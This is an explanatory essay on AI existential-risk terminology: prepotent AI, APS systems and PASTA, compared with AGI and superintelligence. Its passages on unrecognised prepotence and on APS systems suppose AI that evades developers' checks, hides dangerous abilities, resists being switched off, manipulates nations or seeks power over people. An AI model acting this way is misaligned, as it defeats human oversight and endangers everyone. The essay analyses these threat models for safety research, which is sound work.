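# Defining Dangerous AI by Its Risky Features: APS Systems, PASTA and Prepotent AI

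## Why did safety researchers want alternatives to "AGI" and "superintelligence"?

Prepotent AI, APS systems and PASTA are terms that researchers introduced in 2020 and 2021 for artificial intelligence powerful enough to endanger humanity or remake the world. These terms define AI by particular abilities or effects, while the better-known terms "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence" define it by how its intelligence compares with that of humans. The researchers who coined the newer terms thought this comparison could mislead, because an AI system might cause a catastrophe while lacking many human abilities.

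### The older vocabulary

The catastrophe in question is existential, which Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This would include extinction and, Carlsmith argues, a future in which AI systems had permanently taken power from more or less everyone. Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, consider only extinction, because it is relatively concrete and most people would agree that it matters. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), a blogger's response to an interview with Critch, argues that there is much less room to disagree about what extinction is than about which other futures would be as bad.

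AGI has no agreed definition. Broadly, it means AI with a range of abilities comparable to a human's, unlike "narrow" systems that translate or play games but cannot apply what they have learned to other tasks. According to *Artificial general intelligence*, a topic page from the engineers' association IEEE, the term came into common use in the early 2000s, and there is no agreed test for whether a system has achieved AGI.

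High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, is a stricter standard used in surveys of expert opinion. In the version that Critch and Krueger quote, HLMI is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older version, which is much easier to meet, appears in Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It defines HLMI as a system that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

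The term superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in 2014 as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, ranks this as by far the highest bar among the common terms. Transformative AI, the most recent of the four terms, is AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky proposed it in 2016 as a first alternative to the others.

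Much of the debate also concerns power-seeking. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many different agents pursue many different goals. Money is an everyday example, since someone who cannot decide between buying a house and going back to college has a reason to save either way. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep such things, which for an AI system might include computing power or influence. Plenty of harmful behaviour does not involve power-seeking. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. People could suffer badly, but the system is not trying to gain power, and the operators can step in. Carlsmith would consider the system far more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations or resisted the operators' attempts to remove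 it.

### A dispute about the wrong thing

Suppose someone argues that AI could end human life, and begins by supposing that engineers will build AGI. A sceptic can then attack the beginning and never reach the danger. In an interview, Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch described a common reaction among computer scientists: how can anyone worry about extinction when robots cannot yet tie knots or fold laundry? The psychologist Alison Gopnik objects at a deeper level. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she is quoted as saying in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

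The danger could remain even if both objections are sound. A machine that cannot fold laundry might still copy itself faster than people could stop it. Whether a program could plan better than a military's general staff or talk officials into handing over control does not depend on whether "general intelligence" names anything real. An argument that starts from AGI makes the case for danger depend on a dispute about the nature of intelligence, which psychologists have not settled even for humans.

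Before any of the three newer terms appeared in print, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) criticized "human-level AI", HLMI and AGI for implying that we should be concerned mostly about systems that are human-like or sufficiently general.

Critch and Krueger concede that the concept of superintelligence simplifies some arguments. Superintelligence seems physically possible to build and would plausibly be enough to threaten human survival, so the concept is useful for showing that AI could be an existential risk in principle. People go wrong when they treat superintelligence as necessary for danger, rather than just sufficient, and take its absence as a sign of safety.

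### From transformative AI to PASTA

Karnofsky wrote his 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation (now called Coefficient Giving) that was about to make risks from advanced AI a major priority. He wanted a category that tracked impact and left aside questions such as whether machines would have human-like consciousness or emotions. Since the comparison with the industrial revolution leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, under which AI counts as transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

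- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people come to credit as the main driver of such a revolution.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a revolution, for instance as a technology of surveillance or an autonomous weapon.

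Karnofsky intended "transformative AI" to be mostly less restrictive than AGI, HLMI or superintelligence. Systems that read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, and still be poor at most of what people do. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. An important reason was that he saw many paths to it, not all of which required copying most of the functions of a human brain.

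The term "transformative AI" avoided the comparison with human minds, but it was still imprecise. Some writers used it for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and others for changes as drastic as the coming of agriculture. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* calls it "poorly defined and often used ambiguously". Open Philanthropy had to publish a note explaining that, by the term, it meant an extremely large change.

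The term "prepotent AI" followed in mid-2020, when Critch and Krueger published ARCHES. In short, it means AI whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that humanity could not stop. Critch was a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and Krueger was at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal. They wrote for AI researchers who already had some interest in human survival, and ARCHES examines 29 directions of technical research for their potential to protect it.

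Critch and Krueger argue against starting from superintelligence because an AI could be dangerous without meeting Bostrom's full definition. His earlier version, from 1998, requires an intellect that far surpasses even the most brilliant people in almost every area, from original scientific work to wisdom and dealing with others. Critch and Krueger think one well-developed ability might be enough: doing science and engineering better than the world's experts combined, replicating very fast, or manipulating whole nations. They compare replication to a virus that kills a large animal. The virus isn't more intelligent than its host in any natural sense. It only has to solve one specific problem, getting past the immune system, and the host dies as a side effect of the virus copying itself.

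Bostrom's arguments that a superintelligence would be unstoppable seem to assume that the AI behaves roughly like a rational agent pursuing goals. Critch and Krueger also wanted to rely on that assumption as little as possible. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch added that he did not want people to put off the problem until superintelligence arrived. He preferred to look for the "minimum viable existential threats" that might come sooner.

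Critch thought transformative AI was a very good concept, but it did not suit him either. He imagined an AI system that goes door to door selling solar panels so cheaply that the world gives up fossil fuels and geopolitics shifts. That system would be transformative, but people could stop it by agreeing not to answer the door.

Carlsmith's report came out in April 2021, when he worked at Open Philanthropy. The release post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, describes the report as part of the organisation's "Worldview Investigations" project but states that the views are his own. The report sets out the case for existential risk from misaligned AI as a chain of premises and gives a probability for each. For this, Carlsmith needed a class of system whose power-seeking, if it happened, would be worth taking seriously as a route to human disempowerment. He used APS systems,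 which have advanced capabilities, plan in pursuit of objectives, and understand what power over humans would bring. He did not think such a system had to be human-level AI, AGI or a superintelligence, and he explained his problems with those terms in several footnotes.

Carlsmith notes that "human-level AI" can mean a single system that is in some generic sense as intelligent as a human. It can also mean a single system that does whatever a given human can do, though it is unclear whether that human is average, the best, or anyone at all. Or it can mean a level of automation at which machines do roughly every job better and more cheaply than humans. "AGI" is even looser. Some people use it as a synonym for human-level AI, others for a human-like ability to learn, and others for a way of building systems. Sometimes, he writes, the speaker just means "you know, the big AI thing; *real* AI;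 the special sauce". Carlsmith also thinks the usual contrast with narrow AI too easily conflates the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them. A system might do ten thousand jobs well but be unable to learn another, or be able to learn anything but have learned very little so far.

*A Definition of AGI* proposes a measurable standard because the term still lacks a concrete definition, and Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) reports that nobody is sure what would count as reaching AGI. One test experts have suggested is whether a machine can go on the internet and work out how to make a million dollars.

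Carlsmith objects to vagueness and unnecessary strength in the older terms, but he does not reject them outright. The threshold he personally favours is close to HLMI, though he thinks the threat could arise before AI reaches it. He admits that his own weaker condition includes some systems that might not be very threatening, and he doubts that any single capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. He also avoids the term "transformative AI". AI that disempowered all of humanity would be transformative, but he is trying to estimate the probability of that outcome, so he needs a term that describes what might cause it.

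In August 2021 Karnofsky introduced PASTA, the Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, meaning one or more AI systems that together automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It appeared in a series of blog posts for general readers, which argued that this century could be the most important in history and summarised technical reports on when transformative AI might arrive. He said that he was partly trying to get rid of "some unnecessary baggage" in the debate over AGI, since something narrower would be enough to support his conclusion. He did not list the baggage, but it probably included the questions about consciousness and emotion that he had set aside in 2016. PASTA also clearly builds on his essay from that year, whose first condition for transformative AI was that it could do all the work of human scientists.

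The three reports did not arrive at the same complaint independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Carlsmith and Karnofsky worked at the same organisation. Critch and Krueger built their definition on Karnofsky's transformative AI, Carlsmith cited Critch and Krueger, and Karnofsky pointed his readers to Carlsmith's draft.

### Four kinds of definition

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveyed the terms for advanced AI in *Concepts in advanced AI governance* (2023) and sorted them into four kinds.

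| Kind of definition | What it looks at | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| By essence | The form or design of the AI | AGI, superintelligence, human-level AI |
| By path of development | The scientific route to it | Seed AI (AI that improves itself), whole-brain emulation |
| By social change | Its large-scale effects on society | Transformative AI |
| By risk | Particular critical capabilities | HLMI, PASTA, prepotent AI, APS systems |

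All three newer terms count as risk-based, but Maas puts prepotent AI and APS systems under hazardous capabilities and PASTA under scientific ones. This distinction is justified because the definition of PASTA doesn't mention harm, and a system that automated research might cure diseases without causing any. Maas's "risk-based" category includes any capability whose arrival could be a turning point for society.

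These kinds of definition overlap. Critch and Krueger treat prepotent AI as a subset of transformative AI, yet transformative AI is classed under social change and prepotent AI under risk. HLMI is classed under risk because of its economic capabilities, although a standard that covers every task human workers do is about as general as a standard can be. AGI appears under two kinds because one well-known definition, outperforming people at most economically valuable work, belongs under social change.

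According to Maas, the best kind of definition depends on whether someone wants to build AI, study its effects or regulate it. Definitions by essence or by path of development suit builders, who need to say what they are aiming at. Definitions by social change or risk are better for studying AI's effects. Most of the people who coined the three terms were doing this kind of study, as they were analysing dangers and prospects, and none was drafting legislation.

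Regulators have to choose terms especially carefully, because a legal term that fits its target badly leaves a gap. Maas's examples include the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s, which banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. He considers risk-based terms the most promising ground for regulating advanced AI, because public safety depends on whether a system has dangerous capabilities, and it may have them long before it is fully general. But nobody can list every such capability in advance.

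He also argues for keeping "AGI" in public use, for a reason that none of the coiners' complaints addresses. Leading companies say they are trying to build AGI. Citizens who want to question that goal, or hold the companies to account for it, need the word the companies use, even if they doubt that AGI is possible.

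## What is prepotent AI?

Critch and Krueger call an AI system or technology prepotent if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, in a way that is both "at least as impactful as humanity" and "unstoppable to humanity". "Prepotent" is a rare English word meaning very powerful or predominant. Related words in several Romance languages suggest arrogance or despotism, but Critch and Krueger did not intend those connotations.

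### Impact and unstoppability

The impact condition compares the AI's impact with everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Critch and Krueger think it roughly matches Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Read literally, it is more demanding, since Karnofsky asked only for a change on the scale of one such revolution. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch described the condition in the milder way, so he and Krueger probably did not mean to raise the bar.

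A transformation is unstoppable if no group of people alive at the same time could stop or reverse it, even if all of them suddenly agreed that they should. Redirecting the transformation does not count as stopping it. For example, machines that are covering the continents with factories are still prepotent if people can persuade them to spare the forests but cannot make them stop building.

Something is unstoppable in this sense if humanity couldn't stop it even if everyone agreed to. People often use the word more loosely, to mean only that nobody will agree to stop it. Critch thinks that humanity could still stop climate change if everyone agreed to, and could probably give up electricity too, though that would be very difficult. By this definition, neither climate change nor the use of electricity would be unstoppable.

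The definition is less clear about AI that people could turn off only by seriously harming themselves. For example, people might be able to switch off a technology that grows all their food, but they would then starve. Critch considers this kind of dependence a major way for AI to become prepotent, yet the formal definition mentions only what people are able to do, regardless of the consequences. His plain-language version, on the web page for his report with Krueger, is looser and covers AI that would be "impossible or very difficult" to turn off through coordinated effort.

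Whether a system is prepotent also depends on what humanity can do, so a system's status can change even if the system itself does not. For example, a war that destroyed people's resources and ability to cooperate might leave them unable to stop a system they could easily have stopped the year before.

### Three abilities that might be enough

Critch and Krueger think prepotent AI is probably possible in principle, because they see no reason why a species produced by evolution should be unbeatable at controlling its surroundings. They describe three abilities that might make an AI prepotent.

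Technological autonomy here means the ability to outdo the world's experts in science and engineering. An AI with this ability might build other systems that are prepotent, or expand its own research and industry until people could no longer contend with it, just as other animals cannot contend with the spread of human industry. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch imagined a small factory that makes more factories, invents its own materials and builds robots to mine for more. In his scenario, the factory might have nuclear weapons aimed at people by the time they wanted to stop it.

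Replication speed is an AI's ability to copy itself and consume the Earth's resources too fast for civilization to intervene, much as a virus overruns its host. Critch suggested that people might suffocate on the machines or their exhaust, though he finds this less plausible than the scenario of runaway factories.

Social acumen is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger cite the Holocaust as a precedent, attributing it in large part to one man's influential words at a time of geopolitical unrest. Critch's example is an AI that wins public office and brokers deals between countries until it is very hard for anyone to oppose its plans. Whenever people try to organise against it, it divides them again with threats and offers. This case fits the definition awkwardly, because people could presumably stop the AI if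 they all agreed to ignore it. It counts as unstoppable only if being able to stop it includes being able to stay in agreement long enough to act.

Critch and Krueger call such abilities "minimum viable existential risks". The phrase echoes "minimum viable product", start-ups' term for the simplest version of a product that customers can use.

Technological autonomy is too demanding to be called a "minimum", since an AI that outdid all the world's experts in science and engineering would be close to a superintelligence without the social skills. The other two abilities are narrower, but their descriptions already include success. For example, an AI that replicates too fast for anyone to intervene is unstoppable by definition. The examples make it plausible that an AI could be prepotent without being good at everything, but they don't specify how fast it would have to replicate or how persuasive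 it would have to be.

A more general objection is that the definition specifies an effect but not what causes it. The omission was partly deliberate. Critch and Krueger wanted a concept that would stay useful as methods of building AI changed, so they did not tie it to neural networks, goals or planning. An engineer therefore cannot inspect a system for prepotence in the way one might check its speed or memory. The engineer also needs a theory of which abilities produce the effect in which circumstances, and the three examples are only a first sketch of one.

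*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* raises the opposite question of whether it makes sense to speak of a superintelligence that isn't prepotent, and whether such a system could still be an existential risk. The definition seems to allow for one, since people might keep an extremely intelligent system on computers they can switch off. It could still be dangerous if it helped them design new weapons. Critch and Krueger recognise that kind of risk but leave it out of their analysis.

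### From transformative to unsurvivable

Critch and Krueger define three nested categories of AI. The innermost is misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI), which they also call unsurvivable AI.

| Category | What deployment would bring | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | A hugely significant change to the Earth | Perhaps stop or reverse it |
| Prepotent AI | A change of that size that people cannot stop or reverse | Perhaps steer it |
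| MPAI | Conditions in which the human species cannot survive | Nothing that would prevent extinction |

The robot that sells solar panels door to door is transformative but not prepotent. Critch also imagines an AI that is prepotent but survivable. It has taken over the world and looks after everyone's health and education, perhaps forever. People couldn't turn it off, and some would object to it even though their survival didn't depend on stopping it. Critch thinks that if we reflected enough on the value of human autonomy, we might conclude that no unstoppable AI can be aligned.

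Each category has a "deployment event", which happens when an AI already in the category goes into use or an AI already in use enters the category. Because the categories are nested, the events must follow the order of the table, though they may coincide. For example, an AI might transform industry while people could still turn it off, become unstoppable as they came to depend on it, and only much later begin to change the atmosphere in a way that would kill them. People would lose control at the prepotent deployment event, perhaps long before their extinction became certain.

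"Misaligned" normally means that an AI does not act in line with the values of the person or group it is supposed to serve. This is hard to apply to humanity, because people want different things. To separate a misaligned prepotent AI from one that was just not very well aligned, Critch and Krueger called it misaligned only if humanity could not survive it. In the interview, Critch called this a tough decision. He preferred "unsurvivable", because calling extinction the point at which AI becomes misaligned is a value judgement, but some readers of the drafts liked "misaligned" better.

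Critch was right to be uneasy about the word "misaligned". An AI that kept every human alive in permanent misery would be prepotent but not "misaligned" in this sense, though Carlsmith's definition of existential catastrophe would easily cover such a future. When the interviewer, Lucas Perry, said it was a little strange that some futures could be worse than extinction, Critch answered that this was why he thought "unsurvivable" was the better word.

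An AI could lead to extinction without being "unsurvivable", because humanity might die out even though people could have prevented it at every point. Critch and Krueger place such AI between prepotent AI and MPAI, and then mostly set it aside. They also leave open what it means for an AI to "bring about" fatal conditions. If one system builds a second, which then makes the Earth uninhabitable, it isn't obvious whether the first counts as MPAI.

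### Systems with no one in charge

Critch and Krueger define an AI system broadly, as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units. A prepotent AI could therefore be a single program or a whole society of machines. The units don't have to cooperate with each other, and neither do the people who made them.

Critch explained this by distinguishing an AI system from AI technology. He compared a system to a strawberry on a piece of toast, and a technology to jam, which spreads. A developer may correctly conclude that one system is no threat to civilization. But other people will soon copy and modify it, and the developer has not asked what happens once it is in use everywhere.

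The clearest example in ARCHES is an economy of machines. Idealistic people set up companies run entirely by AI, hoping to make finance or manufacturing more efficient or transparent. Later, similar companies move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply raw materials to the others. Eventually the companies can sustain and expand an economy without human workers or customers. People then have nothing to trade, so they have no economic influence over the companies. Critch and Krueger think the machine economy as a whole could be prepotent, even if no single company was. In the interview, Critch imagined AI systems holding board meetings every five seconds while people hoped the economy would not use up the oxygen, or cool the Earth by 30 degrees to make its supercomputers run faster.

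In a smaller example, one group of developers, Group A, deploys a powerful AI that manages an online service for developing machine learning. The AI isn't prepotent, because it lacks one key ability. Another group, Group B, then publishes an algorithm, which Group A's AI finds and uses to acquire that ability. Neither group has built a prepotent AI on its own or tried to make the combination safe. In Critch's view, the most likely risks mostly come from cases where nobody in particular is responsible.

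This broad notion of a system is an advantage of the definition. An argument about one AI's goals would barely apply to the machine economy, in which hundreds of companies might each have a different goal and the danger might come from their combined waste.

### The human-fragility argument

So far, nothing in the definition of prepotent AI implies that it would kill anyone. Critch and Krueger have a separate argument for that:

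1. People can survive only in narrow physical conditions. They need oxygen, liquid water, food they can digest, suitable temperature, air pressure and radiation levels, and air and water free of many poisons. Machines can already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars.
2. A prepotent AI would by definition change the Earth on a global scale, and people could not stop it.
3. The changes might be harmless at first, but many kinds of change would eventually violate one of these conditions if they continued.
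4. Any particular route to extinction is unlikely, but there are many conditions to violate, so the chance that some route leads there is much higher.
5. A prepotent AI that nobody had tried to make safe would therefore probably be unsurvivable.

The fourth step is ordinary probability. If there were 50 independent routes to extinction, each with a 2 percent chance (both numbers are invented), the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. But the routes would probably not be independent. Developers who took care to protect the atmosphere would probably protect the water too, and careless ones might protect neither. The chance of at least one happening would then be lower than 64 percent, though still higher than 2 percent.

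The argument resembles an older one about superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that holds that activating a superintelligent AI before solving alignment would be irreversible, and that the AI would eventually divert resources from human use or do something else incompatible with human life. Critch and Krueger reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the AI has goals, because pollution from a machine economy could also kill people.

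#### Is AI like a random planet?

Critch and Krueger support the last step by comparing an arbitrarily generated prepotent AI with an arbitrarily generated planet. Most planets would kill a human visitor, so we should expect that most worlds such an AI might produce would kill humans too.

A comparison with random planets leaves out the fact that AI systems, unlike planets, are designed. Developers train them for particular purposes, reject many that behave badly, and hope to sell the rest to customers who need a habitable environment. The comparison also leaves out the fact that developers start with a planet people already live on.

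"Arbitrary" is hard to define. The forum post *Counting arguments in AI safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate this. If you draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and then draw a random chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle), how likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If you choose the two ends of the chord at random, the answer is 1/3.
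- If you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, the answer is 1/2.
- If you choose a random point inside the circle and make it the midpoint of the chord, the answer is 1/4.

The question has no answer until someone specifies how to choose the chord. The post applies this point to the argument that an AI's goals would probably be incompatible with human survival because most possible goals are. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticise a similar argument about whether AI would secretly plot against its developers. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares such reasoning with the creationist claim that working organisms are too rare among possible organisms to have arisen without God.

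One commenter on the forum post argued that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of all goals on almost any reasonable way of counting. The author answered that very few of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet a selection process can easily favour legs. We don't know how hard it would be to create a selection process that just as reliably favours AI that doesn't kill us.

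The human-fragility argument is stronger than the arguments about goals because it is based on physical conditions. The range of temperatures that people can tolerate is small compared with the range found on planets, which is hard to dispute. But we can't infer from this how likely a real AI is to push the Earth outside the range people can tolerate. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that the danger depends on the distribution from which the AI is drawn, which in turn depends on how much coordinated effort people put into safety. Strictly, their conclusion covers only AI built with no such effort.

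Critch and Krueger do not try to say how much effort would be enough. They mention the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which implies that we should expect catastrophic failures in complex, tightly coupled systems, and research on highly reliable organisations, which suggests that well-managed hazardous systems can run for decades without incident. A prepotent AI would have to run without incident indefinitely. CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Critch worked, was less cautious. Its announcement, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* (2020), described the existential threat as "arguably inevitable".

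I find human industry a better comparison than a random planet.

People run industry, and they want to survive, yet industry has changed the climate as a side effect. So a system can change the planet dangerously even if people design and select it. People can still correct industry, though, which they could not do with a prepotent AI.

#### How fragile is humanity?

People may be harder to kill than the argument suggests. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, describes how his team tested this. They began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI could conclusively wipe out humans, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then looked for ways AI might do it through nuclear war, disease or climate change.

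Launching all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone, but that AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave places to live, perhaps near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable.

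The gases support the claim that people need narrow conditions to survive. But Vermeer also concludes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, whereas Critch and Krueger worry mainly about side effects. They disagree less than it seems, because Vermeer's AI has to hide its actions and persuade people to help only because people could otherwise stop it. By definition, people can't stop a prepotent AI, so it could change the atmosphere slowly and in full view.

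Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why intervention, adaptation and biological survival would all fail. Calling an AI prepotent implies only that intervention would fail. People might still adapt, for example by building sealed habitats, so the human-fragility argument also requires the changes to happen too fast for people to adapt.

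Critch concludes that people should never make prepotent AI. He compares the Earth's physical conditions to a set of knobs. People don't set the knobs perfectly, but they can correct their mistakes while they control them. He knows many people who would rather build a powerful machine to control the Earth and protect humanity from itself. He thinks their reasoning makes sense but that the plan is far too dangerous, because everyone would die if they got the machine wrong. His conclusion holds even if most prepotent AI wouldn't be deadly, as long as the risk is substantial and nobody could undo the mistake.

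### Prepotence that nobody recognises

Deciding never to build prepotent AI helps only if people can recognise it. Critch and Krueger classify how misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI) might come into use by asking four questions. Did a single team develop it? Did the team realise that it was or would become prepotent? Did they realise that it was or would become unsurvivable? Did they permit its deployment? If all four answers are yes, the deployment was deliberate. Otherwise, Critch and Krueger identify what went wrong by the first question answered "no".

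Developers can fail to recognize that their AI is prepotent in two ways. They may deploy an AI that is already prepotent because they never checked for prepotence or checked badly. Or the AI may become prepotent after deployment, while they are not watching or do not understand what they see. Either way, they planned their safety measures for a less powerful system, so Critch and Krueger think such an AI is especially likely to be unsurvivable.

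If developers reject every system that displays dangerous abilities, they may end up selecting systems that have those abilities but don't display them. A system that can plan and reason about people might also learn to get around developers' checks to achieve its assigned objective. Critch and Krueger add that we can describe this behaviour without deciding whether the system intends to deceive anyone.

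The definition's focus on effects is a serious practical weakness because it makes prepotence hard to recognise before a system is deployed. Doctors can call a disease fatal because earlier patients have died of it, but there are no earlier cases of prepotent AI. Deploying a system to see whether people can stop it is what the concept is meant to prevent. Critch and Krueger accept that recognising prepotence in advance would take a rigorous scientific theory, which they do not claim to have.

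Developers can test how well a system replicates or persuades without knowing how to build a more dangerous one. A commenter on *AI research considerations for human existential safety*, a forum post about ARCHES, was therefore probably too pessimistic in wondering whether predicting a prepotent AI basically requires knowing how to build it. But tests of individual systems would not have caught the AI in the two-group example, which acquired its missing ability only after Group B published the algorithm. For cases like that, Critch and Krueger recommend assessing what publicly available algorithms and hardware could do in combination.

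## What is an APS system?

An APS ("Advanced, Planning, Strategically aware") system is an AI system with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Carlsmith chose these properties to help explain why such a system might try to take power from people. Critch and Krueger instead defined prepotent AI by its effect on the world, which makes it hard to recognise before anyone deploys it.

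### Advanced capability

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world to whoever does them very well. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and strategy in business, war or politics. The system may consist of many smaller systems working together, but it has to automate the tasks almost completely.

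The word "some" makes this a much lower standard than superintelligence. A system that hacked computers better than any human would meet it even if it wrote poorly. A chess program would not, because skill at chess gives little power.

Carlsmith admits that this standard is imprecise. He doesn't specify how many tasks the system must be good at or how much power those tasks must bring. The skills that bring power also change with society. For example, hacking brings power now because banks, hospitals and armies depend on computers with security flaws. If defenders fixed nearly all of those flaws, even the best hacking system might lose most of its power. Carlsmith accepts the imprecision because he thinks his argument doesn't depend heavily on the details, and he invites readers who want a more precise threshold to use their own.

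### Agentic planning

A system engages in agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith has in mind the kind of thinking people do when they plan a trip from New York to San Francisco, or work out the safest way to cut down a tree and then do it. They use a model of the world to work out what different actions would cause, then choose an action whose results score well on the criteria they care about. By contrast, pulling your hand off a hot stove is more like a reflex.

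People disagree about whether even humans really think this way. Carlsmith avoids the controversy by requiring only that the system do something close enough to planning that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner. We can predict that someone with an early flight will pack the night before, without knowing how their brain stores the plan. Similarly, a system can count as a planner whatever algorithm it runs.

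Carlsmith excludes thermostats from this standard because they do nothing close enough to planning with a model of the world. People say that a thermostat is "trying" to keep a room at 20 degrees, and this does predict when it will turn on the heating, but not what it will do when it would need a plan. If someone leaves a window open, the thermostat will run the heating all night, whereas a person who wants to stay warm will close the window. Carlsmith also emphasises the word "planning" because people are less tempted to use it loosely. For example, hardly anyone would say that a microwave is planning to warm their food, though they might say that it is trying to.

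Carlsmith lists many things that he does not assume about a planner:

- It need not contain an explicit objective function, meaning a formula that scores outcomes.
- It need not maximise expected utility, which would mean weighing the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choosing the action with the highest total.
- Its objectives need not be simple, long-term or the same in all circumstances.
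- It need not plan all the time, and people may be unable to tell when it is planning.
- It need not be able to modify itself or go on learning.
- It need not act directly in the world. A system that only answers questions could be a planner.
- It need not be a single unit. Several systems that do not plan could form a planner together.

Carlsmith illustrates the last point with a company that wants to automate its chief executive's long-term strategy. One system proposes plans, and a second predicts how much each plan would earn. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for other systems. Together the four systems pursue the objective of making the company rich, though none of them does so alone. A developer therefore couldn't show that a product was safe just by showing that no component was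 an agent.

### Strategic awareness

A planner has strategic awareness if its models of the world represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Carlsmith suggests that such a system could match people at answering questions about its own prospects, such as what extra computing power would let it do, or what would follow if it kept its operators from switching it off. It must also use the same models when it makes plans, so reciting the answers isn't enough.

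Carlsmith applies the second and third properties to several systems that existed when he wrote the report, or that he could easily imagine.

| System | Does it plan? | Is it strategically aware? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, it only reacts to the temperature | No |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Yes, it uses a model of the game to choose moves | No, its model covers only the Go board |
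| Self-driving car | Yes, in various cases | Probably not, as it relies on route maps and short-term predictions of traffic |
| Language model that only writes out a business plan | No, it does not use the plan to pursue an objective | No, even if it knows a lot about power |
| The automated chief executive | Yes, as a whole | Yes, as a whole |

The business plan is the least obvious case. Suppose someone asks a language model for an excellent business plan, and the model produces detailed steps for raising money and beating competitors. The model has written a plan, but it didn't choose its words in order to get rich, so if nothing else is going on, it hasn't engaged in agentic planning.

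Someone who understands the definition perfectly may still not know whether a particular system meets it. Carlsmith thinks a model trained to predict text might do something like agentic planning internally as it produces its output, and that the output might not reveal this. AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft, carries out complex strategies over long periods, but he couldn't tell how far it weighed the long-term consequences of its actions.

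### What each property does in the argument

In a 2022 talk, Carlsmith described advanced capability as being powerful enough to be dangerous if the system goes wrong. He considers planning and strategic awareness necessary for the worry about power-seeking to arise.

A system without advanced capability might scheme to gain power, but it would be poor at hacking, persuasion and anything else that might help it succeed, so people could probably deal with it.

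A system without agentic planning might be brilliant at designing weapons on request. But it would have no reason to seek power, because power is a means to an end and the system doesn't choose its actions for their results. People could still use such a system to do terrible harm, but that is a different danger from the one Carlsmith analyses.

AlphaGo is an example of a system without strategic awareness. Its objective is to win at Go, and more computing power would help it do so. But its model contains only board positions, so it can't plan to obtain more computers or resist being switched off.

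A system with all three properties could see that power would help it, try to gain power, and perhaps succeed. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident. An APS system with the wrong objectives might try to spread and to outwit the people containing it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but has no such aims.

### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is that the following will all be true by 2070:

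1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, in any situation they would meet in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the APS systems that people deploy will seek power in unintended ways and with large effects, such as more than a trillion dollars of damage in total.
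5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until more or less all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This loss of power will be an existential catastrophe.

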